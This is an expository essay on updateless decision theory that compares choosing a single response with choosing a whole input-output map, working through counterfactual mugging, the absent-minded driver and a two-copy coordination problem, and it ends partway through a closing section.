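# Choosing a single response or a whole input-output map in updateless decision theory

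## The decision problem that both rules address

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose. In the textbook procedure, the agent first revises its probabilities based on what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the revised probabilities. Updateless decision theory (UDT) omits the revision. The agent still chooses using the probabilities it held before it observed anything, even for possibilities that its observations have since ruled out.

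Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members had been collecting problems that the standard decision theories seem to get wrong. In his original version, the agent chooses the best response to the observation it has just made. In February 2010 he changed the theory so that the agent chooses a complete plan, with a response for every observation it might make, and then follows the plan for the observation it did make. The two versions give the same answer on the problem that best shows the point of the theory, and it is not obvious that they should ever differ.

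### Agents and worlds as programs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S. S receives an input string X, which contains all of the agent's memories and sensory data, and must return a response string Y. Because X includes memories, the input in a problem with several steps is the whole history of observations so far. Answering "run S" doesn't settle what to return, because the question is what S should be.

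A world is a program too, one that calls S wherever the agent has a decision to make. Dai treats the physical universe as such a program, or more generally as a mathematical object with S embedded in it. An agent that does not know which world it is in has a list of world programs and preferences about their execution histories, or how they run. If what it wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another, its preferences reduce to a probability for each program and a utility for each way that program could run. Dai also allows preferences that do not separate this way, with a single utility function over the histories of all the programs together. He leaves open the problem of translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

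In this picture, choosing Y means settling that S returns Y on input X. Every program that calls S with input X then receives Y and continues from there. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. The choice also has logical consequences for programs that never call S but contain a different routine whose output matches S's on some or all inputs. The standard example is a predictor who worked out last week what S would do today. S's response today cannot cause last week's prediction, but the two must match because they result from equivalent computations.

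An instance is one occurrence of the agent's computation. The agent deciding now is an instance, and so are a copy of it in another room, the same agent at a later time, and a predictor's calculation of what the agent will do. If S is deterministic, any two instances with the same input give the same response.

### What the mathematical intuition supplies

Tracing the consequences of a response is easy when a world program is short and calls S explicitly, but hard in general. The underlying problem is that S is a fixed program, so it returns one particular value on input X. Asking what would have followed from another value means supposing something mathematically false, and there is no settled account of how to answer such questions.

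Dai avoids the puzzle by assuming a component he calls the mathematical intuition. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) defines it as a function M that takes an input X, an output Y and a sequence E of execution histories, one for each world program. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the worlds would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on X. For each pair of X and Y, these probabilities sum to one over all E. The 2009 rule weights the utilities of the histories by these probabilities and returns the output with the highest total.

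The theory does not specify how M arrives at its numbers. McAllister points out that even the extent of M's access to the worlds' source code is unspecified. Dai treats uncertainty about mathematical facts as an unsolved problem, and describes the use of expected utility to handle it as a temporary placeholder. The rule therefore leaves a large part of the algorithm undefined. In small examples, it is usually clear what numbers any sensible M would produce, and the examples rely on this.

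### Why the agent does not condition on its input

In this design, the input determines only which calls to S the agent is deciding about. It does not change the probability of any world program.

In ordinary problems, the agent chooses the same response whether or not it updates on its input. Suppose that some world program never calls S with input X, and that nothing in its run depends logically on what S returns for X. That program contributes the same amount to the expected utility of every possible response, so it cannot affect which response ranks highest. A Bayesian would set the program's probability to zero and scale up the others, which does not change the ranking.

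Dai gives an example to show that an agent can get the results of Bayesian updating without updating. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. It earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The agent's input is the history of draws so far. If that history is one red ball, the agent's response matters only in the orderings that begin with red, and in four ninths of these the second ball is also red. Under a logarithmic score the best probability to state is the true frequency, so the agent should answer 4/9, as would an agent that had updated on the first draw. In Dai's sample run the predictions begin 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375, which match the share of red among the remaining balls.

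The two procedures give different answers when a world where the agent does not receive X still depends on what the agent would return if it did. Conditioning on X removes that world from the calculation, even though the agent's choice affects it.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem. Omega, the forum's name for an honest and very good predictor, tosses a fair coin. On one side, it asks the agent for $100. On the other, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 when asked. The agent learns of the arrangement after the toss, when Omega is already asking for the money. Nesov specifies that the agent had no chance to commit itself beforehand and will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. A commenter under the post traced the idea to an earlier version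 by a philosopher named Korff, which Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007.

Dai writes the story as a short world program. In his version Omega asks for the money on heads, whereas in Nesov's it asks on tails. The agent starts with a balance of 100. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts 100 from the balance if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S returns on "heads" and adds 10,000 if the prediction is "give $100".

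If the predictor is perfect and utility equals the final balance, an agent that pays ends with 0 on heads and 10,100 on tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so paying has an expected utility of 5,050. An agent that refuses ends with 100 either way. The difference is 4,950, which is the expected gain Nesov gives, so S should return "give $100".

The predictor can be far from perfect. Dai requires only that paying make a prediction of payment more likely by a large enough margin, which his program determines. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability p if S pays and q if S refuses. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000p and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000q, so paying is better if p exceeds q by more than one percentage point. The mathematical intuition has to supply p and q.

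If the agent updates first, it receives "heads" and gives heads probability one and tails probability zero. It then refuses to pay, because paying leaves it with 0 and refusing leaves it with 100. Before the toss, the same agent would have ranked paying above refusing by 4,950, and would have signed a contract binding itself to pay if offered one. Its preferences reverse when it sees the coin, although it had already allowed for that result.

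The refusal rests on the assumption that "heads" proves to the agent that the coin fell heads. If Omega makes its prediction by running S on the input "heads", then S receives "heads" once whichever way the coin lands. An agent that thinks it might be the run inside the predictor cannot rule out tails, so it can update and still pay. An updateless agent does not need to ask which of the two runs it is. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, makes a similar point about games. A step at which the predictor's move depends on the player's strategy is equivalent, for the purposes of the decision, to a step at which the player herself moves with the same information, so both steps are instances of the same decision and the player's response applies to both.

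### Whether to pay

Many readers found the answer absurd, because the coin has already landed, the agent will not get the $10,000, and paying leaves it $100 poorer. One commenter on Nesov's post asked why anyone should use an old prior when a better-informed posterior is available. The usual reply is that a person who wants to be the sort who pays has to pay when asked.

That reply is weaker than its defenders suppose, because someone already standing in front of Omega may no longer want to be that sort of person. It is stronger in Dai's setting, where the question is what S should be. A programmer who writes S before the toss and wants a high average balance will write the version that pays. In a symmetric variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, and in either case pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides is certain to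 gain $9,900, while one that never pays gains nothing.

A more illuminating objection comes from a commenter who invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. If the agent might have met No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying means forgoing that $10,000 in the No-mega case. Let r be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, with Omega the only alternative. Paying gains 4,950 × (1 − r) on average and refusing gains 10,000 × r, so the agent should pay if r is below about 33 per cent. (A commenter who set the loss at a tenth of the prize got 9/29, about 31 per cent.) An updateless agent uses this r even after it has met Omega. UDT recommends whichever policy scores best under the prior, which is not always paying, so an agent with a strange prior will act strangely and continue to do so.

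Both of Dai's rules are updateless, so a reader who thinks the agent should keep its $100 has the same objection to both.

### Responses and maps

To solve the No-mega problem, the commenter listed all four ways of assigning an action (give or don't give) to each of two situations (meeting Omega and meeting No-mega). Each of these assignments is an input-output map, or map for short, which is a function that gives one response for each input the agent could receive. Other writers call it a policy or a global strategy.

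Dai's program for counterfactual mugging also yields four maps, if we suppose that the agent could receive "tails" as an input and has the same two responses to it. The table gives each map's prior expected utility with the perfect predictor, meaning the expected utility under the probabilities held before any input arrives.

| Response to "heads" | Response to "tails" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Prior expected utility |
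|---|---|---|---|---|
| give | give | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| give | refuse | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| refuse | give | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| refuse | refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The second column has no effect on the numbers because, on tails, the program uses Omega's prediction about "heads" and never calls S with "tails". A willingness to give on tails therefore costs nothing, and two maps that differ only in that column tie for best.

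Dai was already considering whole maps in 2009. For the urn, he suggests that S could approximate the right predictions by generating random maps from histories to predictions and computing the average score of each. In a comment under the post, he describes an ideal S as a giant lookup table that its creator, given unlimited time, would fill in with the best output for every input. But the algorithm specified in the post looks for the best output Y for the input X it has received, rather than searching over whole maps.

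Both rules lead to the same choice in counterfactual mugging. An agent that considers only its response to "heads" compares 5,050 for paying with 100 for refusing, and pays. An agent that compares all four maps chooses one of the top two rows, looks up its response to "heads", and pays. The rules can lead to different choices only when the value of a response to one input depends on the response to another, as it does in the problem with two copies of the agent that led Dai to revise the theory.

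## Choosing the response to one input

Under Dai's original rule, now usually called UDT1.0, the agent waits until it has an input and then chooses a response to that input alone. To choose, it needs some expectation of how it would respond to other inputs. In some problems its choice depends entirely on that expectation.

### The calculation

McAllister writes the quantity that the agent maximises as

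EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

X is the input received, Y is a candidate response, and E is a sequence of execution histories, one for each world program. M(X, Y, E) is the probability the mathematical intuition assigns to E if the algorithm returns Y on X, and U(E) is the utility of E. Σ_E is a sum over every E the agent considers possible.

For each candidate Y, the agent multiplies the probability of each E by its utility and adds up the products. It returns the candidate with the highest total. If two candidates tie, the formula does not specify which to return. The agent repeats the calculation when another input arrives.

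There is no separate term for the prior probabilities of the worlds. When the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, these probabilities are part of U:

U(E) = w₁·u₁(E₁) + w₂·u₂(E₂) + …

w₁ is the prior probability of the first world, and u₁ measures how well that world goes, so M has to cover only how each program would run given the response. The input X appears only in M, so receiving X does not change the weights.

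### What the agent assumes about its other responses

Supposing that S returns Y on X doesn't specify what S returns on other inputs. But a world program may call S on X and later on another input X′, and M cannot assign a probability to a run of that program without also estimating what S returns on X′.

It helps to write this out for an agent with only two possible inputs. Let V(y, y′) be the prior expected utility if S returns y on X and y′ on X′. The formula then becomes

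EU_X(y) = Σ_y′ q(y′ | y) · V(y, y′)

where q(y′ | y) is the probability that S would return y′ on X′, supposing that it returns y on X. Any M that handles this problem contains such a q, whether or not anyone has written it down. The rule has two readings, which differ over whether q can change with y.

On what might be called the linked reading, the response to one input may imply something about the response to another, because the same algorithm produces both. This reading fits Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which counts everything that follows logically from a response among its consequences. If two inputs differ only in an irrelevant label, for instance, the reasoning on one should parallel the reasoning on the other. Dai relied on such links, and until early 2010 he assumed that an agent that allowed for them would arrive at the best map by choosing one response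 at a time.

Later expositions often use a fixed reading, on which q stays the same whatever y is. The agent does not revise its expectation about its response to X′ while comparing responses to X. The agent at each input is then like one player in a game where all the players want the same outcome and each treats the others' moves as independent of her own.

The two readings can recommend different choices in a small example. Someone tosses a fair coin, shows it to the agent, and lets it ask for $10 or $20. The agent gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. On the linked reading, an agent that is sure its two requests match compares $20 with $10 and asks for $20. On the fixed reading, if q is the probability that the agent would ask for $20 on the other side, asking for $20 is worth 20q and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q). The agent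 should therefore ask for $10 whenever q is below one third. An agent convinced that it always asks for $10 will keep asking for $10, which makes its belief correct.

The linked reading doesn't specify how strong the link is, because there is no agreed method for deciding what else should change when we suppose that S returns a different value on X. M could extend the supposition to every similar input, to a few, or to none. In the last case, the linked reading gives the same answers as the fixed one.

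The fixed reading leaves out where q comes from. To predict its response to X′, the agent has to work out how it would choose there, but choosing there requires predicting its response to X. Requiring the predictions to be correct does not always narrow the options to one. In the coin example, "always $10" and "always $20" both meet that requirement.

In such cases the recommendation comes from the unspecified M, so two agents could follow the formula exactly and still ask for different amounts.

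### Instances that share an input

Both readings concern the agent's responses to *other* inputs. Under either reading, changing the response to X would change it everywhere a world program calls S with X, because S is deterministic. The agent therefore cannot hold fixed what another instance does with the *same* input.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this matters. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the usual analysis, each player holds the other's move fixed. Defecting then earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both players defect and get 1 each.

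Now suppose that both players are copies of S and receive the same input X, so the world program calls S on X twice. If S returns "cooperate", both players cooperate, and if it returns "defect", both defect. One player can't defect while the other cooperates, because S would have to return two different values on the same input. The agent therefore compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

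This does not require the copies to care about each other. A utility function that counts only one player's payoff gives 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whichever player that is. The result is the same under both readings of q, because the problem has only one input.

This depends on the inputs being identical. If one copy sees "player 1" and the other sees "player 2", their choices are no longer certain to match, and M has to estimate how likely a match is. Suppose that each copy also wants only its own payoff. If each holds the other's response fixed, both defect. If each instead believes that the other will match its choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 5 − 4r, so cooperation is better when r exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

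The argument also does not extend to two unrelated programs. In a comment under his 2009 post, Dai imagined Omega asking two people to each design an AI. At the end, the AIs play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. Dai thought it would be rational for the two people to defect if they played the game in person. He reasoned that they should therefore build AIs that defect, even if that meant adding an exception to the decision algorithm, and he was unhappy with a theory that needed exceptions.

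### The absent-minded driver

Two instances can share an input without any copying or prediction if the agent has a bad memory. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced such a problem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. If he takes the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area (payoff 0). The second exit takes him home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel at the end of the road (payoff 1). The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

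He therefore has the same input at both intersections. If his only responses are "exit" and "continue", he can't get home, because a driver who exits does so at the first intersection. Exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth 1.

He does better if he can randomise. Let his response be a probability p of continuing, with a fresh random draw at each intersection. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

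0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. Continuing with probability 2/3 is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. He ends up in the disastrous area a third of the time, at home two ninths of the time and at the motel four ninths of the time. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection would be worth 5/4.

This applies the single-response rule to one input. The agent runs the world program from the start for each candidate p, using that p wherever the program calls S, and returns the p with the best result. With only one input, choosing a map is the same as choosing a response to that input, so the whole-map rule also gives 2/3.

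### Choosing again at an intersection

Piccione and Rubinstein thought the example paradoxical because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan as soon as he reaches an intersection, although he always knew he would reach one. In the version without randomising, he has planned to continue. At an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now appears to be worth half of 4, or 2, while continuing is worth 1. But if he is someone who exits, he never reaches the second intersection, so he must be at the first, where he should continue.

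The conflict remains when he can randomise. Let α be the probability he gives to being at the first intersection. If he now chooses a new p for the rest of the trip, his expected payoff is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second intersection on two thirds of his trips, so Piccione and Rubinstein set α at 3/5. With that value, continuing with probability 2/3 appears to be worth 1.6, and switching to p = 1/3 appears to be worth 1.8. Yet a driver who uses 1/3 throughout gets only 1 on average. Continuing with probability 4/9 is the only strategy the driver would not want to revise in this way. Viewed from the bar, it is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than 4/3.

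The calculation wrongly keeps α fixed as p changes, even though the driver can be at the second intersection only if he continued at the first. Commenters on Dai's post about the problem, *The Absent-Minded Driver* (September 2009), pointed this out. One of them also showed that letting α vary with p is not enough. The formula then becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. This formula counts a trip through both intersections twice, although the driver collects only one payoff.

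A later paper, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997), puts the puzzle in terms of a program. The driver runs a program that computes the rational strategy. At each intersection he can type Y to carry out its answer, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some other fixed probability p*. If he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, typing N looks better for some values of p*. The single-response rule does not allow that assumption, because a driver who types N on this input types it at the first intersection and uses p* for the whole trip. His expected payoff is then 4p* − 3p*², which is never more than the 4/3 he expects from typing Y, so he types Y.

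### Changing the choice at one intersection only

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. As Piccione and Rubinstein report their argument, the driver controls only what he does at his current intersection, although he knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other one. He should therefore treat his behaviour at the other intersection as given and ask whether he can gain by changing his action at the current one.

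Suppose that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, so that α is 3/5. Exiting now gets him 4 if he is at the second intersection, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues, he gets 1 if he is at the second intersection. If he is at the first, he gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, the same as exiting, so he has nothing to gain by changing his plan.

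For any probability q of continuing at the other intersection, the same calculation gives continuing here an advantage of (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) over exiting. The numerator is the slope of the curve that the driver maximised in the bar, so the advantage is zero only at q = 2/3, and both approaches lead to the same strategy.

The two tests are still different. If a driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, he is indifferent about what he does at this one, so exiting for certain looks just as good as following the plan. But if he exits for certain whenever he reaches an intersection, he gets 0. The one-intersection test confirms that 2/3 is stable, but it gives the driver no reason to choose 2/3 when he gets there. Without randomising, no strategy passes the test, because his best action at this intersection is always the opposite of what he does at the other. Always continuing,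 which is worth 1, is still the best plan available in that case.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every optimal strategy passes the test. Dai points out that in other problems, suboptimal strategies can also pass. He asked why Aumann and his colleagues had not simply told the driver to remember the best plan, or to recompute it at each intersection.

Research on games with imperfect recall treats the one-intersection test as a form of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) contrasts it with evidential decision theory, in which a player who changes her action now takes this as evidence that she made the same change on earlier visits and will make it on later ones. The causal version can consider combinations of actions that no strategy allows. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games*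 (2024), a driver whose strategy is to exit must be at the first intersection, so he reasons that he can continue once, exit at the next intersection and get home. No strategy he could have chosen in the bar would get him home for certain.

This approach does guarantee that a stable strategy exists if players can randomise. *Imperfect-Recall Games* states this for its causal equilibria, and Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) show it for a family of related equilibria in every finite game.

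A proposal by Gilboa, which Piccione and Rubinstein discuss, takes the separation further by treating the driver as two agents. Each is equally likely to reach an intersection first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. The symmetric solution is again to continue with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time, the agent who exits is the one at the second intersection, so the expected payoff is 2, more than the original driver can get from any strategy. He cannot do the same because he would need two different responses to one input.

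Piccione and Rubinstein questioned whether the driver must treat his other choice as fixed. They asked why he should regard a change of action as a one-off event that reveals nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They found both ways of reasoning plausible and did not choose between them. That seems reasonable for a human driver, whose state of mind may differ between intersections. There is less room for doubt in Dai's setting, because the agent is a deterministic program and its input contains everything it could use to tell the intersections apart.

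### Doing without the probability of being at the first intersection

The single-response rule never uses α, which Dai considered a weakness. In a comment under his post on the driver, he wrote that UDT gets the right answer but is not very satisfying as an account of belief, since a driver at an intersection surely has some opinion about which one it is.

*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) gives an example showing that an agent can bet sensibly without such an opinion. A passenger with the same bad memory as the driver sits in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection. At the start of the trip, the car has a 1/4 chance of reaching the end of the highway. At an intersection, the passenger should put that chance at 1/3, though he has learned nothing that he did not expect to learn. A seller offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the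 end. The ticket loses $5 on average by his probability at the start, but gains about $3.33 by his probability at an intersection.

An updateless passenger can use the original probabilities throughout if he counts how many tickets he will buy, instead of changing the probability at each intersection. If he buys at one intersection, he buys at every intersection the car reaches. Half the time he buys one ticket and loses $30. A quarter of the time he buys two and loses $60, and a quarter of the time he buys two and both pay, for a gain of $140. He gains an average of $5 per trip, so he should buy at intersections. He should still refuse at the start, where a ticket loses money on average and he can tell that he is not at an intersection.

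### Random strings as inputs

The driver must randomise to get an expected payoff of 4/3, but S is a deterministic program. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai therefore has the world program give S a random string at each intersection. S exits on a third of the possible strings and continues on the rest.

But the strings are inputs, so the driver no longer has a single input that covers both intersections, and his two instances will often receive different strings. Suppose one of three equally likely strings is drawn independently at each intersection. The best maps have him exit on exactly one string, which makes p equal to 2/3. There are three such maps, one for each string, and each is worth 4/3.

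Suppose an agent applies the single-response rule after receiving string 1. If it expects to continue on strings 2 and 3, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 1, so it exits. If it expects to exit on one of the other two, continuing is worth 4/3 and exiting is worth 1, so it continues. The same comparison applies to strings 2 and 3, so an agent that reasons in the same way about each string will either exit on all three and get 0 or continue on all three and get 1. If it is certain that it responds to every string alike, it compares 0 with 1 and continues.

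To get 4/3, the agent has to expect the same one of the three best maps no matter which string it receives, but the formula for EU_X(Y) gives it no way to select one. In Dai's solution, S decides the fraction of strings on which to exit, which is already a choice about the whole map.

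## The two-copy problem on which the rules differ

The trouble with the driver's random strings can also arise without randomness or forgetting. In February 2010, Dai described a problem with only two inputs in which an agent that reasons the same way about each input gets nothing.

Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses option A or option B, without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

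Both copies run the same program S, and their inputs differ only in the number. Let S(1) be the response S gives to the input "1", and S(2) its response to "2". The copies win if S(1) is A and S(2) is B, or the reverse. Without the numbers, they could never win, because they would receive the same input and give the same response.

| S(1) | S(2) | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
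| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

An agent that compares all four rows can choose one of the two that pay, and its copy will choose the same one. The single-response rule compares only S(1) = A with S(1) = B, or S(2) = A with S(2) = B, and neither comparison determines a row.

### Dai's argument

To find out what A is worth, the copy with the number 1 has to know what S(1) = A implies about S(2). Dai goes through both possibilities.

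Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The two copies then choose the same option whether copy 1 chooses A or B, so both responses are worth nothing.

Now suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both responses are worth $10, so the agent is indifferent and might as well choose A. But the other copy goes through the same reasoning on the input "2", is also indifferent, and also chooses A. The two copies get nothing, although each expected $10.

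Dai concluded that neither implication can be right. If an agent expects the copies' choices to match, they do match, and it loses. If it expects them to differ, they still match, so its expectation is false.

The example surprised Dai because he had been relying on links between responses. He called these links logical correlation, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky. They don't help here, even though the two instances run the same program and want the same thing. Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory had the same fault, but said he did not understand it well enough to be sure.

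### Where the argument uses symmetry

Nesov objected to Dai's step from "S(1) = A implies S(2) = B" to "S(1) = B implies S(2) = A". S is a fixed program, so at least one of S(1) = A and S(1) = B is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. What follows from S(1) = A therefore doesn't constrain what follows from S(1) = B. Nesov added that Dai had left out the mathematical intuition's probabilities, which need not be symmetric.

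Assigning probabilities to the copy's choice does not help if the probabilities are symmetric. Suppose the agent thinks that its copy will choose the same option as it does with probability m, whether that option is A or B. Choosing A and choosing B are then each worth 10(1 − m). The two responses tie for every value of m, so an agent that is unsure about its copy has no more reason to prefer one of them than an agent that is certain.

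Dai replied that the two cases can have different results only if something in the algorithm treats them differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that did. Nesov answered that "1" differs from "2". The probabilities depend on what the agent can prove with limited resources, and therefore on details of how the program is written. In his view, the asymmetry is in the mathematical intuition, and the formula does not show it.

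That could be true of some agents, but not every asymmetry is useful. Suppose the agent holds its copy's response fixed and leans towards expecting A from S on any input, perhaps because it knows that S breaks ties alphabetically. Each copy then expects A from the other and returns B, so they lose again. The agent needs to lean, if only slightly, towards a *pairing* of inputs with outputs, such as 1 with A and 2 with B. If copy 1 gives 51 per cent to S(2) = B and copy 2 gives 51 per cent to S(1) = A, then copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and they win. Nesov thought that the mathematical intuition might supply a small lean of this kind, but nobody in the discussion showed why it would favour the same pairing on both inputs.

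The tie-break also treats the two inputs alike. For example, "choose the option that comes first in the alphabet" gives A on both 1 and 2. A tie-break that gave A on 1 and B on 2 would win, but it would already be an input-output map, and the single-response formula gives no reason to choose it over one that gives A on both.

One reader asked whether the copies could randomise. If each independently chooses A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A fair coin reaches that maximum and earns each copy $5 on average. Another reader pointed out that Omega has given each copy a unique number, so a fixed strategy that uses the number does better than chance.

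### Pairing 1 with A

Several readers had no difficulty with the problem. Mitchell Porter said he imagined being copy 1, and the mapping A = 1, B = 2 came to mind as part of the longer mapping from A = 1 to Z = 26. Because it had come to him unprompted, he thought it was probably a natural one for his copy to think of too. He therefore chose A, hoping that his copy had arrived at the same mapping and chosen B.

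Another commenter said that pairing 1 with A and 2 with B made more sense than the reverse, and that readers should reject Dai's appeal to symmetry because receiving "1" and receiving "2" are not really symmetrical. The commenter is right about the inputs, which are different strings that any winning program has to respond to differently. But swapping A and B leaves the payoffs unchanged, so the preference for pairing 1 with A comes from alphabetical order and not from anything the agent wants.

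Porter's method also isn't the single-response rule, because he chose a whole map before he chose his response. He thought of a complete assignment of options to numbers, judged that his copy would think of the same one, and then looked up the option for his own number.

His particular map depends on convenient labels. One reader replaced A and B with a "blegg" and a "rube", and had Omega warn each copy that the other might have heard them in a different order. He suggested sorting the copies' labels and the options' labels alphabetically and matching them up. McAllister asked what would happen if the two agents had different source code and Omega labelled them ♠ and ♣. The agents might represent the symbols differently, so they might not put them in the same order. The other readers disagreed about the order. Some put spades first because that is the usual listing in bridge, while one put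 clubs first because it comes first alphabetically. Copies of one program do not have this problem because they share the program's ordering, even if it is arbitrary.

Dai thought these replies missed the point. He was asking whether an agent could solve the sample problem by considering logical correlations alone. The problem was not meant to be hard, and he had given a way to solve it in the same post. More generally, he complained that readers tend to respond to a decision problem by describing how they would decide, when the task is to design an algorithm that would solve that problem and every other one it might face.

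One of the critics replied that maximising expected utility works if the agent tends to break ties as Porter did, and that an agent without this tendency would want to develop it if it expected such problems. Someone answered that this sounded like a decision theory of deciding to use the best decision theory. That answer is fair, because an agent that works out which tie-breaking habit would serve both copies is comparing maps, which Dai's original rule never does.

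### McAllister's defence of the original rule

In a separate discussion, McAllister argued that Dai gave up the original rule too quickly. The rule leaves the mathematical intuition M unspecified, and the agent wins for a suitable M.

He set this out in the notation of McAllister's own account of the theory. There is one world program, which runs S once on "1" and once on "2", and it has four possible execution histories. In E both runs return A. In F, S returns A on 1 and B on 2. In G it returns B on 1 and A on 2, and in H both runs return B. Utility is the sum of the two copies' winnings, so F and G are worth 20 while E and H are worth 0. McAllister then chose an M that is certain of the following:

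| Input | Response | History that M predicts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | F | 20 |
| 1 | B | H | 0 |
| 2 | A | E | 0 |
| 2 | B | F | 20 |

Copy 1 compares 20 with 0 and returns A, while copy 2 compares 0 with 20 and returns B. History F occurs, as both predicted. McAllister thought the predictions for the rejected responses were sensible too. Copy 2 returns B, so if someone interfered with copy 1 alone and made it return B, the result would be H.

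Nesov called this cheating because, in his view, McAllister had chosen the winning strategies and then treated them as if they had been part of the mathematical intuition from the start. McAllister replied that he was only proving that some agents that follow the original rule win, so Dai did not need a new rule to find one. Nesov answered that the same method can "prove" the existence of an agent that makes the worst possible choice in any situation.

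We can easily construct one here by keeping the first two rows of the table and having M predict G if S returns A on 2 and H if S returns B on 2. Each prediction is compatible with the response it is paired with. Both copies now expect 20 from A and 0 from B, so both return A and get nothing.

McAllister then looked for general conditions on M that would exclude such cases without mentioning which responses win. He proposed three:

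- M is certain which history would follow from each response.
- The agent gets the utility that M predicts for the response it actually gives.
- If someone changed the response to one input and left the response to the other input alone, the history that resulted would be the one M predicts for the changed response.

The third condition gives M the fixed reading from the previous section, with a correct belief about the other copy. Suppose that S returns A on both inputs. M must then predict that A on 1 leads to E, worth 0. By the third condition, it must also predict that B on 1 leads to G, worth 20, because copy 2 would still return A. But an agent with those predictions would return B on 1, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning excludes B on both inputs, so only two versions of M remain, one for each winning pairing.

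This answers the charge of cheating, since none of the conditions refers to winning, but it doesn't settle which of the two versions the agent has. McAllister said that the builder could choose by alphabetical order. Nesov objected that the builder cannot choose M's output for a particular game, because M is a general algorithm for estimating how world programs run and the builder has to accept whatever it computes. M could assign probability 1 to copy 2 returning B only if it could derive this from something, and Nesov saw nothing in the problem that would allow that. He expected M to assign a lower probability.

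Leaving the choice to the builder raises a further difficulty. The two versions of M correspond to the two winning maps, so a builder who chooses between them is choosing a map for both copies. The builder, in constructing M, therefore provides the coordination that the single-response rule could not.

Nesov nevertheless thought that a solution from the copies' own point of view should exist. He agreed that it is easy to see how the agent could coordinate the copies before it receives a number, because both responses then depend on one decision, and much less clear how a copy that has received "1" could control one that has received "2". But two agents who have never had anything in common could face the same problem, and he expected a solution for them too. Dai answered that he had tried to let each copy decide locally in the original theory, and had changed the theory because of this problem.

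Dai also asked whether McAllister's approach would work for agents with different preferences. In his example, two otherwise identical agents each choose C or D. If they choose the same option, they get nothing. If they choose different options, the one that chose D gets 5 and the one that chose C gets 4, so each prefers to be the one that chooses D. Dai saw no principled way to decide between the two successful outcomes. McAllister was not optimistic that his conditions would be enough in general, and he suspected that in some other game the third condition might rule out every agent that wins.

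### A version without a tie

The two winning pairings in Dai's problem are equally good, so the original rule may seem to lack only a good tie-break. A commenter suggested this under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018), a post by Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong). Slepnev had written that his approach solves Dai's problem if we assume some way of breaking ties, and the commenter asked whether that assumption wasn't basically the revised theory.

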